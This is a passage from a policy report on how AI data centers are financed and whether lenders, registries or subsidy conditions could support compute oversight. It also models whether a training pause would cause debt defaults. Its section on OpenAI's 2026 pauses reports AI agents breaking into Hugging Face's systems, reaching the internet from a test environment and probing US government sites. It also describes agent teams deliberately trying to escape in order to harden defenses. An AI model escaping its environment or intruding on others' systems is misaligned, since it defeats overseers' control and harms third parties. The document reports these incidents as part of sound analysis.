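Bank supervisors are of limited use for overseeing AI developers because their job is to keep banks sound, and a profitable loan to a reckless developer may be safe for the bank. They also generally can't pass a borrower's records to an AI agency without special permission. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to stop using reputational risk as a reason to discourage lending to lawful businesses. American officials who privately urged banks to avoid a particular developer would be doing something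 close to what the order forbids. Supervisors also see less when banks arrange a loan and sell it to investors, because the loan then leaves the banks' books.

### Disclosure to investors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reach some of the companies that bank supervisors can't. Federal securities law lets it decide what companies must tell public investors. Companies must also file their most important contracts, which is why anyone can read CoreWeave's covenants. The SEC could ask for a standard table of compute by site and major customer. Moreira Tomei and colleagues want companies to report how compute is allocated, among other subjects, in a standard form.

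Under the current rules, companies can remove details that are not material to investors and would help competitors. CoreWeave gave this justification for removing the names of its customers and sites. To require such details, the SEC would have to explain why investors need them, since protecting the public from AI isn't its job. Its climate disclosure rule is a discouraging example. The SEC adopted the rule in March 2024, paused it a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. A disclosure rule would also miss SPVs that borrow only from private funds.

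### A registry of claims on chips

Lenders already file notices with the state of their claims on equipment, but anyone searching those notices has to know the borrower's name. Aircraft lenders have a better system under the Cape Town Convention, a 2001 treaty. They record their claims on aircraft and engines in one online registry, run from Ireland, which anyone can search by manufacturer, model and serial number. An earlier recorded claim generally ranks ahead of later and unrecorded ones, so a lender that fails to register may lose priority to other lenders.

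That incentive has worked well. More than 80 countries have joined since the aircraft rules took effect in 2006, and registration is now a routine part of aircraft finance. Government export lenders discount their minimum premiums by up to 10% for airlines in countries that adopted the treaty's strongest creditor protections.

A registry can't make a government cooperate, though. In 2022, after Western sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 foreign-leased planes worth about $10 billion. Russia had joined the treaty and the owners' claims were registered, but most of the planes stayed in Russia.

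A similar registry for AI hardware could work by rack. The example campus has about 1,400 racks worth roughly $4 million each, and CoreWeave's lenders already collect rack serial numbers. An inspector could look up a rack's lender, and through the lender find the SPV and its tenant. Congress could create the registry without a treaty, since the United States has long kept a federal record of claims on aircraft. That would also be much faster than a treaty. The railway version of the Cape Town system took 17 years to take effect after it was signed, which is several generations of GPUs.

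The registry would miss hardware that nobody has borrowed against, and wouldn't show where a rack is or what it computes. Technicians can also move GPUs between racks. Belfield's proposed registry of all advanced chips would go further, and governments could refuse large numbers of chips to companies that break AI rules. Lenders would have no commercial reason to maintain those extra records, so a government would have to require and pay for them.

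### Conditions on guarantees from chip makers

Chip makers have more influence over frontier developers than most lenders do, because they deal with the developers directly. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus already requires the site to use almost only Nvidia equipment. A guarantor could also require a developer to report large training runs or admit independent inspectors. Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing* describes a leasing plan with money from firms such as Apollo and KKR, and the lease could include similar terms for its duration.

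The US government can most easily require an oversight condition abroad, where it can attach one to the export licenses that chip makers need. For a campus in Ohio, it would probably need a new law or a chip maker willing to volunteer. Nvidia has little reason to volunteer, since a strict condition might send a customer to Google or Broadcom. Suppliers could avoid that problem by all acting together, but this might break antitrust law. The condition could also end just as a developer became more powerful, because Nvidia's guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

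### Conditions on public money

Governments have the clearest right to set terms when they are paying. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, companies that accept federal money for chip factories must not expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and may have to repay the money if they do. Federal lenders also ask about export rules. The US Treasury's *SpinLaunch Transaction Documentation*, for a deal with a space company, includes export controls in the same section as sanctions and bribery.

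Tax abatements can give local governments access to the hardware. Haskell County, Texas, agreed to an abatement for a data center built by the developer Crusoe, and the property covered includes servers and racks. Texas law requires such agreements to let local officials inspect the property. The inspections are meant to check that the company built what it promised, but officials could also record the equipment while they are there.

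A federal agency can add only the conditions that its statute allows, and a county has nobody who can evaluate a training run. Counties also compete for data centers, so one that asked difficult questions might lose the project to another. Companies that don't want the conditions can realistically decline the subsidy when tax breaks are small compared with the cost of the chips.

### Would lenders enforce the rules?

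Lenders would be policing the same computing that generates the money to repay their loans. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) reports that GPU lenders increasingly consider contracted revenue and how heavily customers use the hardware. A lender that learned its borrower's main customer had hidden a training run from regulators would probably be repaid if it said nothing, but if it reported the run, it might lose the customer whose payments were going to repay the loan.

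Kraakman would make the gatekeeper, here the lender, liable. Banks already face penalties for failing to report suspected money laundering, and American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. Liability clearly made them file, but many reports are filed mainly to avoid penalties, and investigators can't look closely at most of them. GPU lenders would have far fewer borrowers to watch, but they might respond to liability by asking fewer questions, since a lender can't report what it doesn't know. A duty to collect specific facts, such as serial numbers and the name of every large customer, would be harder to avoid than a duty to report suspicions.

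Private credit makes enforcement harder. Universal Asset Owners' *The universal owner is now the lender of the AI build-out* (2026) cites the Bank of England's finding that AI accounted for more than a third of private credit deals in 2025, up from about 17%. Regulators don't examine private funds the way they examine banks. The SEC tried to tighten its rules for these funds in 2023, but a federal court struck down the new rules the following year. The pension funds and insurers that supply the money could demand more disclosure, and Universal Asset Owners urges them to make fund managers report direct loans separately from SPV and supplier financing. That disclosure is meant to protect investors and wouldn't cover how the chips are used.

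### Hardware and deals out of reach

A company that pays for chips out of its profits has no lender to inspect them. Google, for example, can train its models on its own TPUs in its own buildings. Even when hyperscalers borrow, they often sell ordinary corporate bonds, whose holders normally have no right to visit a data center or ask for serial numbers. Rules that worked only through secured loans would therefore burden neoclouds and developers such as Anthropic the most, and give the richest companies an advantage. A registry of all chips would avoid this problem, but it would not depend on financing.

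Borrowers can also look for money in other countries. Zankore's lenders for its Indonesian GPUs came from five countries, and a neocloud that disliked American conditions could try banks that don't apply them. But it would still need American chips, and Zankore's experience suggests that this matters more than the lenders' nationality. Its $3.1 billion loan stalled partly because the new American license requirement for chips made banks cautious, even though the government hadn't ordered them to be. This is the best evidence so far that financing can strengthen compute oversight, although the banks were also worried about AI debt in general.

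Politics is the more immediate obstacle in the United States. The Trump administration opposes robust AI regulation. It revoked the federal reporting rules and is challenging state laws, so lenders have few AI duties to enforce. It has loosened some controls on chip sales to China, approving Nvidia's H200 among others. But it still restricts the most advanced chips, and in November 2026 it extended the rules to remote access. The first AI covenant is therefore most likely to cover export compliance. European supervisors have more room to act, because the EU already has AI rules that a covenant could cite, and Crédit Agricole, Deutsche Bank and Société Générale helped to sell CoreWeave's May loan.

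## Would a pause in training cause missed debt payments?

Before ordering AI developers to pause training, a government would want to know whether they could still pay for their data centers. Developers owe little of the industry's debt directly. They pay rent and compute fees to cloud companies and SPVs, which use the money to repay lenders. If a pause stopped those payments, lenders and guarantors would soon lose money too. People who think debt locks in training expect this to happen, while those who think finance hardly affects training expect the payments to continue. The outcome depends on which activities the pause stops.

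### Four kinds of pause

A developer can halt one training run, or stop all training and keep selling the models it already has. A government or court could ban new releases, whether or not training continues, or order companies to switch the hardware off.

| Event | Do the developer's payments stay due? | Does revenue continue? | Who loses money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run stops | Yes | Yes | The developer, which loses some work and time |
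| All training stops, inference continues | Yes | Yes, at least at first | The developer, which pays for chips it may not need |
| A ban on new releases | Yes | Yes, but it may shrink as the models age | The developer, then guarantors and lenders if its cash runs out |
| An order to switch the hardware off | Depends on the contract and on whom the order binds | No | The developer, or the hardware's owner and its lenders |

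Pausing a single training run is becoming routine. OpenAI's new monitoring tools trigger a pause if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, and Anthropic has built a similar tool, according to Fortune (2026). A developer that pauses a run can use the chips for other work the same day, and it still owes its suppliers the same amount.

A court or a government would probably have to order a release ban or a shutdown. In November 2026, California nonprofits asked a court to stop five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The Trump administration is unlikely to order either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

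### What Anthropic owes whether or not it trains

Anthropic's prospectus and its amendments describe a frontier developer's bills in unusual detail. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the first version, from October 2026, listed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with chip leases. The November 10 amendment listed $900.9 billion in total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

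*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's minimum payments to the three largest cloud suppliers. Willison (2026) quotes the terms for a fourth supplier, SpaceX, from that company's prospectus.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | If Anthropic wants less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
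| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | Until May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

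The first three minimums together average about $34 billion a year. As far as these terms go, none of the four suppliers would excuse Anthropic from paying if it stopped training. But Anthropic can meet the minimums without training by spending the money on serving customers. If Google compares spending with the minimum only at the end of the contract, Anthropic could also spend less during a pause and catch up later, whereas yearly checks would require it to pay for the shortfall sooner.

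### Half a year without training

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. At the end of September it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so half a year's research compute came to

9.7 ÷ 131 ≈ 7%

of the money it had on hand. That is roughly what Anthropic would waste if it stopped all training for six months and left the research chips idle. It would have spent the same $9.7 billion if training had continued, so a pause wouldn't bring a missed payment any closer as long as customers kept paying.

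In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds, 77% more than in the second. Even if all of that had gone to research, half a year of research at that rate would cost $19.7 billion, or 15% of its cash. Sean also counts $14.8 billion of undrawn credit. Anthropic's cash and this credit together are about twice what it has to pay suppliers in the year to September 2027.

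The SpaceX contract, under which Anthropic rents part of the Colossus and Colossus II clusters, is easier to leave. Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice, but rent stays due during that period. A three-month pause would therefore cost Anthropic $3.75 billion in rent, just under 3% of its cash, even if it gave notice immediately. In a year-long pause, giving notice on the first day would cut the bill from $15 billion to about $3.75 billion.

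SpaceX would then lose up to $11.25 billion of rent that year unless it found another customer, and Anthropic might lose the chips to a rival. SpaceX can give notice too, so Anthropic can't count on keeping the clusters until 2029. A short notice period makes it cheaper for a developer to stop, but it also makes lending against the developer's rent riskier.

### OpenAI stopped some training twice

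OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the closest thing to a real test. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It checked each workload before restarting it.

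In late July, OpenAI also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models improve by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. On August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold, along with many workloads for a model called Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the company didn't answer questions about when the slowdown began.

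During the pause, OpenAI still used its chips for smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. New monitoring also used compute, equal to roughly 20% of the inference that OpenAI monitored. OpenAI said the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how many chips were idle.

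OpenAI paused again on September 25, after another agent had reached the internet from a test environment. According to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), the pause covered all training, evaluation and inference with tools for the most capable models. OpenAI still released a new model four days later. It used the pause to strengthen its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to escape and fixing the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

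No lender was publicly reported to have reacted to either pause. Banks did struggle in September to sell an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data center in New Mexico, which they were offering to other investors at 89–91 cents on the dollar. The data center is part of a building program that Oracle leads with OpenAI and SoftBank. But 高, in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, attributes the trouble to concern about Oracle's heavy borrowing and its credit rating, which S&P had cut in July to one step above junk.

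The lack of a reaction is only weak evidence that lenders would tolerate a longer pause, because both pauses were short and OpenAI kept selling its products throughout. The company has said it expects to "hit pause" again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), so lenders may get used to pauses.

Share investors may have been more sensitive. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, 高 reports that Anthropic postponed its share sale from October to November partly because AI leaders had called for a slowdown. By mid-November, the company had still set terms for selling up to $64 billion of shares.

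### What happens as the models age

A ban on new releases would hurt a developer more slowly, as customers who pay by usage moved to better models. Businesses that pay this way brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn.

A simple projection shows how long its cash might last:

cash at end of year = cash at start + revenue − compute payments − other costs

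Anthropic began October 2026 with $131.9 billion. Its payments in the first year are $70.7 billion. The other $380.9 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $117 billion a year. Mowshowitz reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which implies that Anthropic's other costs were about $5 billion. Suppose those costs stay the same, Anthropic raises no new money, and revenue starts at the third quarter's $17.0 billion and changes at a steady rate:

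| Revenue each quarter | Cash left in September 2027 | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 10% | $128 billion | Not before 2031 |
| Stays the same | $109 billion | Spring 2029 |
| Falls 10% | $94 billion | Late summer 2028 |
| Falls 20% | $81 billion | About June 2028 |

By a crude estimate, Anthropic could pay its bills for about 20 months even if revenue fell by a fifth every quarter. Payments will probably rise gradually instead of jumping in late 2027, so the money could last longer. Anthropic could also sell shares, draw on its credit or cut other costs. But a company with shrinking sales would find it much harder to raise money, and suppliers might ask for payment in advance.

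The financial effect of a ban would depend mostly on its length. If revenue fell 10% a quarter for six months, Anthropic would take in about $4.9 billion less than if sales held steady, which is under 4% of its cash. Over two years, the same rate of decline would cost it about $49 billion, ten times as much.

The projection also supports part of the argument that debt makes developers harder to stop. Anthropic would run out of cash in 2029 even if its revenue stayed flat, because it has reserved compute for a much larger business. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for slow growth, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. But Anthropic signed the Google and Amazon deals in the table later, in March and April 2026, and the plan still assumes some growth. A release ban that lasted for years could leave it with less revenue than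 that plan assumes.

Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter even though its models seemed weaker than its rivals', which suggests that customers don't leave a developer within weeks when its models fall behind. However, demand for AI was growing quickly and probably hid some losses. A ban on training that covered every developer would also keep rivals from releasing better models. Customers could still move to free models that they run themselves, some of them made in China, and those would keep improving if the ban didn't cover them.

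OpenAI has less room than Anthropic to absorb a pause. In July it expected its operations and investments to use $278 billion more than they brought in over 2026–2030, according to a *Financial Times* report that 高 cites. That forecast assumed revenue would grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. OpenAI therefore depends on new money from investors even without a pause. If a pause frightened them off, OpenAI could miss payments much sooner than Anthropic, even while its existing products were selling well.

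### If someone orders the hardware off

An order to switch the hardware off would stop inference as well as training, so revenue would stop too. Anthropic could still pay its compute and other costs for the year to September 2027, about $91 billion, with no revenue and have about $41 billion left. Smaller companies, and developers that rely on new investment, would have trouble paying much sooner.

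Two kinds of contract clause usually determine whether the payments would stay due during a pause. A force majeure clause excuses a company from obligations it can't meet because of an event outside its control, such as a flood or a government order, but many of these clauses don't excuse a customer from paying. A change-in-law clause divides the cost of new rules between the parties and sometimes lets one of them renegotiate or leave. AI companies have published very few clauses of either kind.

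Whether a pause caused missed debt payments would depend largely on which company the pause order bound. Take-or-pay contracts generally require the cloud company to have the capacity ready. If a government forbade a developer to use chips that the cloud company could still run, the developer would probably have to keep paying. If the government told the cloud company to shut the building down, the cloud company couldn't provide what it had sold. Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. That term is probably meant for late construction, but Anthropic could argue that it also covers a shutdown. The loss would then fall on the cloud company, or on an SPV and its lenders.

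Chip leases usually protect the owner better. American commercial law treats many equipment leases as a form of financing, under which a business that has accepted the equipment must keep paying even if the equipment becomes useless to it (a "hell or high water" obligation). If Anthropic's TPU lease works this way, Anthropic would owe rent on racks it was not allowed to switch on. Building leases such as Meta's at Hyperion raise a similar problem, because the landlord can still provide the building when the computers inside are off.

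Courts differed on whether government closures during the COVID-19 pandemic excused tenants from paying rent. In 2021 a federal judge in New York ruled that the clothing chain Gap still owed rent on a shop it had closed. The same year a Massachusetts court excused a Boston café from rent for the months when the state banned indoor service, because the lease allowed it to run only a café with indoor seating. A tenant legally barred from using its data center for anything would have an argument like the café's. A ban on training alone would be a much weaker excuse, because the tenant could still sell inference.

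If the customers did stop paying, lenders would notice within weeks. CoreWeave's May 2026 loan requires a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.35, measured over three months. Suppose that its SPV normally has 1.5 times as much cash as it needs for debt payments. If its customers then paid nothing for one month, the ratio would be

(1.5 + 1.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.0

even before subtracting that month's running costs. The SPV could just about pay its lenders, but it would be in breach of the covenant. After a second month without payments the ratio would fall to 0.5, and the SPV would need its reserve or more cash from CoreWeave. Pausing all training for a year would cause no breach at all if the customers kept paying.

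Guarantors would lose more in a shutdown than in an ordinary default. Broadcom could not resell TPU racks for much if no one could legally run them, so its backstop for Anthropic could cost it close to the full amount still owed on the covered loans.

A government could prevent many of these defaults by suspending debt payments in the same law that ordered the pause. In 2020 Congress let homeowners with federally backed mortgages postpone payments for up to about a year. Doing the same for data centers would be harder because private lenders would want compensation and each borrower owes far more. But a short suspension would keep lenders from seizing hardware during a temporary pause.

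### Evidence that would settle it

We would learn the most about the effects of a hardware shutdown from the contract terms we don't have. Regulators could ask developers and cloud companies how their agreements treat a government order, and whether missing a payment for that reason counts as a default. Some of these terms may come out in court first. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide to data center disputes already has a section on lawsuits over take-or-pay compute contracts.

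The most useful evidence about a release ban would be how quickly a model's revenue falls as it ages, especially after a competitor releases a better one. Developers have these figures by model and by month. If sales of a typical model halved within six months of a better rival's release, a long ban on one developer would be very dangerous for its lenders. The effect of a ban on all developers would be easier to judge from periods when no company released a much better model.

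Researchers could also use bond prices to test whether lenders care about pauses. They could compare CoreWeave's bonds with those of other risky technology companies around OpenAI's August and September announcements, since OpenAI's contract backs one of CoreWeave's loans. However, those pauses lasted days or weeks, and the rent on OpenAI's Ohio campus doesn't start until 2028. A pause of several months, after payments on that scale had begun, would be a much better test.

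## Would a cut in AI spending spread through credit markets?

Lenders could lose money in a slowdown even if every AI company kept paying its bills. If Meta or OpenAI planned fewer data centers after a pause, investors would expect less demand for the existing ones, and debt backed by those buildings and chips would lose value. Pension funds, insurers and banks hold much of that debt. A government that expected a pause to cause them losses would have a reason not to order one, whatever it thought about the dangers of AI.

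### How one customer's plans affect other borrowers

Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, describes how the damage could spread without anyone defaulting. Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, starts from the fact that many separate deals depend on a handful of technology companies:

1. A large customer cuts its spending plans but honors its existing contracts.
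2. Investors mark down several bonds, shares and private loans at once, because they all depend on that customer.
3. Lenders become less willing to finance new projects or refinance old ones.
4. Borrowers with different customers can't replace loans that fall due, which deepens the slowdown.

Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of bonds from several SPVs that all have the same tenant. A bond's price moves by roughly

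price change ≈ −duration × change in yield

where duration is about the average number of years until the investor gets the money back. If the duration is eight years and news about the tenant adds one percentage point to the yield, the fund loses about 8%, or $800 million, although nobody has missed a payment.

Now take a developer with a different tenant, whose $1 billion loan at 6.5% falls due. Its interest is $65 million a year and it has $72.8 million of cash to pay it, a coverage ratio of 1.12, the same as Hyperion's. Lenders who have just lost money elsewhere ask for 8.5%. If they want the same ratio, and we ignore repayments of principal, the most the developer can borrow is

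72.8 ÷ (1.12 × 0.085) ≈ $765 million

The owners have to find the other $235 million or risk losing the building, although their own tenant is paying as before.

This danger is greatest for borrowers with short loans. A vehicle that has sold 20-year bonds doesn't need new lenders for a long time, but a developer that used a construction loan usually has to replace it within a few years.

Separate data center debts can depend on the same customer. Meta owns 20% of a second data center venture, in El Paso, Texas, and funds run by BlackRock own the rest. A vehicle called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion in bonds for it, in addition to the $27 billion raised for Hyperion. Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. The lenders behind CoreWeave's $7.5 billion loan in 2024 included CDPQ, which manages pension money in Quebec.

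### Official warnings grew stronger during 2026

In January, BIS (2026) judged that the AI boom's risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". It added that the boom depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations, and that share prices were far higher than debt prices implied.

By March, the BIS was calling the SPV deals "shadow borrowing". It listed three ways they could spread a shock: an SPV might fail to refinance, private lenders might pull back when conditions worsened, and guarantors might have to pay. Banks are exposed to all three because they give the SPVs credit lines.

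The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that losses on loans to AI companies could make a fall in their share prices more dangerous for the financial system. In January 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would take about 0.4 percentage points off global growth.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, found bubble-like prices in parts of the AI industry in May, including speculative data center projects. They saw nothing like the household debt behind the housing bubble, but thought credit would matter more if AI companies came to rely on borrowing to fund capital spending. By the third quarter, three of the four biggest spenders were spending more than their businesses brought in.

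The European Central Bank (ECB) changed its emphasis most clearly. Its May review of financial stability began with the energy shock caused by war in the Middle East, but its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) put AI valuations first among the risks to the outlook. The November review concluded that banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but that losses could reach them through investment funds and other non-bank firms.

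According to *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander 2026), a Swedish report on the review, large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at the end of June, well above the debt on their balance sheets. Colliander also reports that hyperscalers account for nearly 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run, and that their bonds pay higher spreads than those of equally rated companies, which may mean that investors find the agencies' ratings too generous.

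*ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the ECB compared the AI boom with the dotcom bubble. According to Colliander, the ECB also compared it with the American mortgage bubble, but did not call AI a bubble. Colliander also writes that the hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed in July, when its bets on AI with borrowed money went wrong and its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion. Sales of AI debt shrank over the next two months but didn't stop, so the fund's losses were not enough to close the market.

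### A stress test of AI debt

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, tried to estimate the losses in a severe case and described the results in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* He began by adding up the debt that pays for AI infrastructure:

| Type of debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' unsecured bonds | about $520 billion |
| Project and data center loans | about $250 billion |
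| Private credit (Hepp's own estimate) | about $200 billion |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | about $60 billion |
| Loans to specialist compute providers, secured on GPUs and other assets | about $35 billion |

The total is just over $1 trillion. Hepp then asked how much of it depends on the same customers, and what would happen if investors suddenly decided that AI debt was much riskier. In his scenario, AI-linked shares lose $10–14 trillion in value.

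If a cut in AI spending lowered share prices, loans secured on shares would be affected fastest, because a lower share price could push a loan over its limit relative to the value of its collateral. Project loans would be affected only if the tenant's credit weakened, the borrower broke a covenant or the loan needed refinancing. The strongest companies would first face higher interest rates on new borrowing.

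Hepp estimates that lenders would permanently lose $60–140 billion, which is 1% or less of the fall in share values and 6–13% of the debt in the table. If the hyperscalers repaid all their own bonds, the losses would fall on the other $545 billion, and lenders would lose 11–26% of it. By comparison, the IMF estimated in 2009 that losses on American loans and securities in the financial crisis would reach about $2.7 trillion.

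Private credit funds and specialist AI lending vehicles would take the first losses, followed by the pension plans, endowments and insurers that fund them. Banks would lose less because they mostly hold debt that gets repaid earlier. Few of these lenders rely on short-term funding that could be withdrawn quickly, and their loans rarely trade. Hepp therefore expects a slow series of failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower valuations rather than a sudden crash.

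The upper estimate could be too low. It leaves out about $675 billion of leases that hyperscalers have signed but not yet begun, and Hepp couldn't measure suppliers' guarantees. Like the bond insurers that failed in 2008, the guarantors could be short of cash just when lenders needed them to pay. AI companies are also borrowing quickly. If the debt doubled and loss rates stayed the same, lenders would lose $120–280 billion.

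Hepp calls the scenario an illustration, not a forecast. He didn't model a government-ordered pause, but he does treat regulation as a possible trigger. His list of events that could weaken demand for paid AI capacity includes a July proposal by American lawmakers to let the government shut down the most powerful models, as well as a strong free model from a Chinese laboratory. Lenders could therefore start charging for the risk of a pause before any government has the power to order one.

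### Oracle's campus in New Mexico

About 20 banks lent $18 billion to build Project Jupiter, a data center campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Oracle had agreed to lease. According to TMTPost's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, the campus is central to Oracle's $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with compute. In the summer of 2026, the state land commissioner rejected part of the plans, which forced delays.

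By September 18, banks were quoting the loans at 89–91 cents on the dollar. A week later, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice reserving its right to delay payments. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reports that spreads jumped that day on notes for other projects in which Oracle would be the tenant, then partly recovered before the close. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt also rose, and its bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents, although rising long-term interest rates had lowered the price of most long bonds.

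The reaction was quick but narrow. Peck describes stress in Oracle's debt and in notes that depend on rent from Oracle, which is the second step in Schmedders's account. The stress did not clearly reach the fourth step, in which borrowers with other customers can't refinance. The banks' losses were also bearable. A 10% discount on $18 billion is $1.8 billion, or about $90 million for each of 20 banks if they lent equal amounts.

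The case is an imperfect guide to a pause. Oracle was the weakest hyperscaler, and its heavy borrowing had already worried lenders, so the commissioner's decision explains only part of the discount. A delay at one site is also weak evidence of what a national halt would do. Peck argues that bond investors should take some comfort from the hyperscalers' ability to back away from data center commitments. That applies to Oracle's own bondholders, but the project's lenders would have to wait longer for their money.

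In November, an unnamed seller offered for sale about $500 million of loans made to a dozen data centers, including the New Mexico site (Ehsan 2026, *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million*). The seller may have been worried or just wanted room for new loans.

### Meta's outlook and Pimco's sale

On October 30, S&P Global Ratings kept Meta's AA- rating but changed its outlook to negative, which means it may lower the rating within two years. Schmedders points out that S&P did the same for the debt of Beignet and Sopaipilla, the Hyperion and El Paso vehicles.

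S&P was concerned that Meta was spending too much. It expects Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). Meta's debt would rise from about 0.1 times its earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times in 2027. S&P also expects Meta to run a cash deficit of $71 billion in 2027, according to Rijo's *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (2026).

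If Meta spent $71 billion less in 2027 and nothing else changed, it would break even while still spending about $154 billion, more than in 2026. A cut might therefore make Meta more likely to keep its promises. Hyperion's bondholders could gain from this, because they depend mainly on those promises: Meta guarantees much of the campus's value if it leaves. A cut would hurt lenders who need new orders to be repaid, such as those behind CoreWeave's August loan, which runs longer than the company's customer contracts.

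Schmedders reports that funds run by Pimco, the largest buyer of Hyperion's bonds, put about $18 billion into that Meta deal in 2025 and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data center in April 2026, then sold about half of each holding at a profit by late October. Other investors were evidently still willing to buy roughly $14 billion of this debt. Prices fell later, which Schmedders attributes to the very large volume of new bonds. On that explanation, the market was straining under too much borrowing while none of the four biggest spenders was cutting back.

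Share prices fell much further than bond prices. Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, about a third of the fall in Hepp's scenario. AI shares rallied at the end of November.

### The Zankore loan

Zankore's $3.1 billion loan for GPUs in Indonesia is an example of a deal stalling when several worries coincide. Citi and four other banks promised the whole amount and expected to sell much of it to other lenders by the end of October, but in December they still had not. Until they do, the loan reduces what each bank is willing to lend to the next AI project.

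Nvidia had agreed to buy any capacity that Zankore couldn't sell, up to 100 megawatts, for six years, which would cover the project's whole first phase. But the companies had not settled the terms, according to Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026). CFi.CN's *英伟达31亿AI芯片贷款销售遇阻 背书仍未敲定* (2026) adds that Zankore hadn't signed the final financial model that lenders need, and that the banks must wait for an American export license. The license rule took effect after the banks missed their October deadline, so it can't have caused the whole delay. The loan pays 3.30 percentage points over SOFR, less than CoreWeave paid in May.

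S&P had also said that it might lower Nvidia's AA rating because of concerns about the company's management and governance. A downgrade would matter far beyond Indonesia because lenders to many neoclouds rely on Nvidia's promises. If Nvidia's credit weakened, all of those promises would be worth less at once, even though the neoclouds have different customers.

### Did construction or training slow down?

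Credit conditions do not seem to have slowed training. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed security failures, and the largest companies planned to spend more in 2027.

There are more signs of delay in construction, mostly among weaker borrowers. Oracle says Project Jupiter is on schedule, despite delays from the land commissioner's decision. Zankore needs its license and loan before it can fill its first halls. The neocloud Nscale has promised capacity to Anthropic, but in September it had no binding financing for the infrastructure it needs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Considers Billions in Credit Backing for Nscale’s Anthropic Center* (2026). Nvidia was considering billions of dollars of credit support for one of Nscale's data centers.

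If Nvidia provides financial support, the project will probably go ahead, and more of the risk will move to Nvidia. Stronger companies can keep the buildout going this way after ordinary lenders pull back, as long as they remain creditworthy themselves.

### Would governments protect the boom?

One reading of these events is that governments would now hesitate to pause or slow AI development because savers would lose money, and that they would hesitate more as the debt grew.

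Hepp's numbers support only part of this argument. Losses of $140 billion would hurt, especially for pension plans, but the United States could absorb them because they are less than 0.5% of its annual output. The fall in share prices would do more damage. Economists commonly estimate that households spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar their shares fall in value. If Americans owned all the shares in Hepp's scenario, they would spend $300–420 billion less a year, around 1% of output. The true figure would be lower because foreigners own some of the shares.

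The stock market is therefore the stronger reason to avoid a pause, and it would remain one even if companies paid for every data center in cash. Debt adds to the problem by making the losses harder to reverse, because a developer that has lost its building to its lenders can't easily get it back, even if share prices recover in a month.

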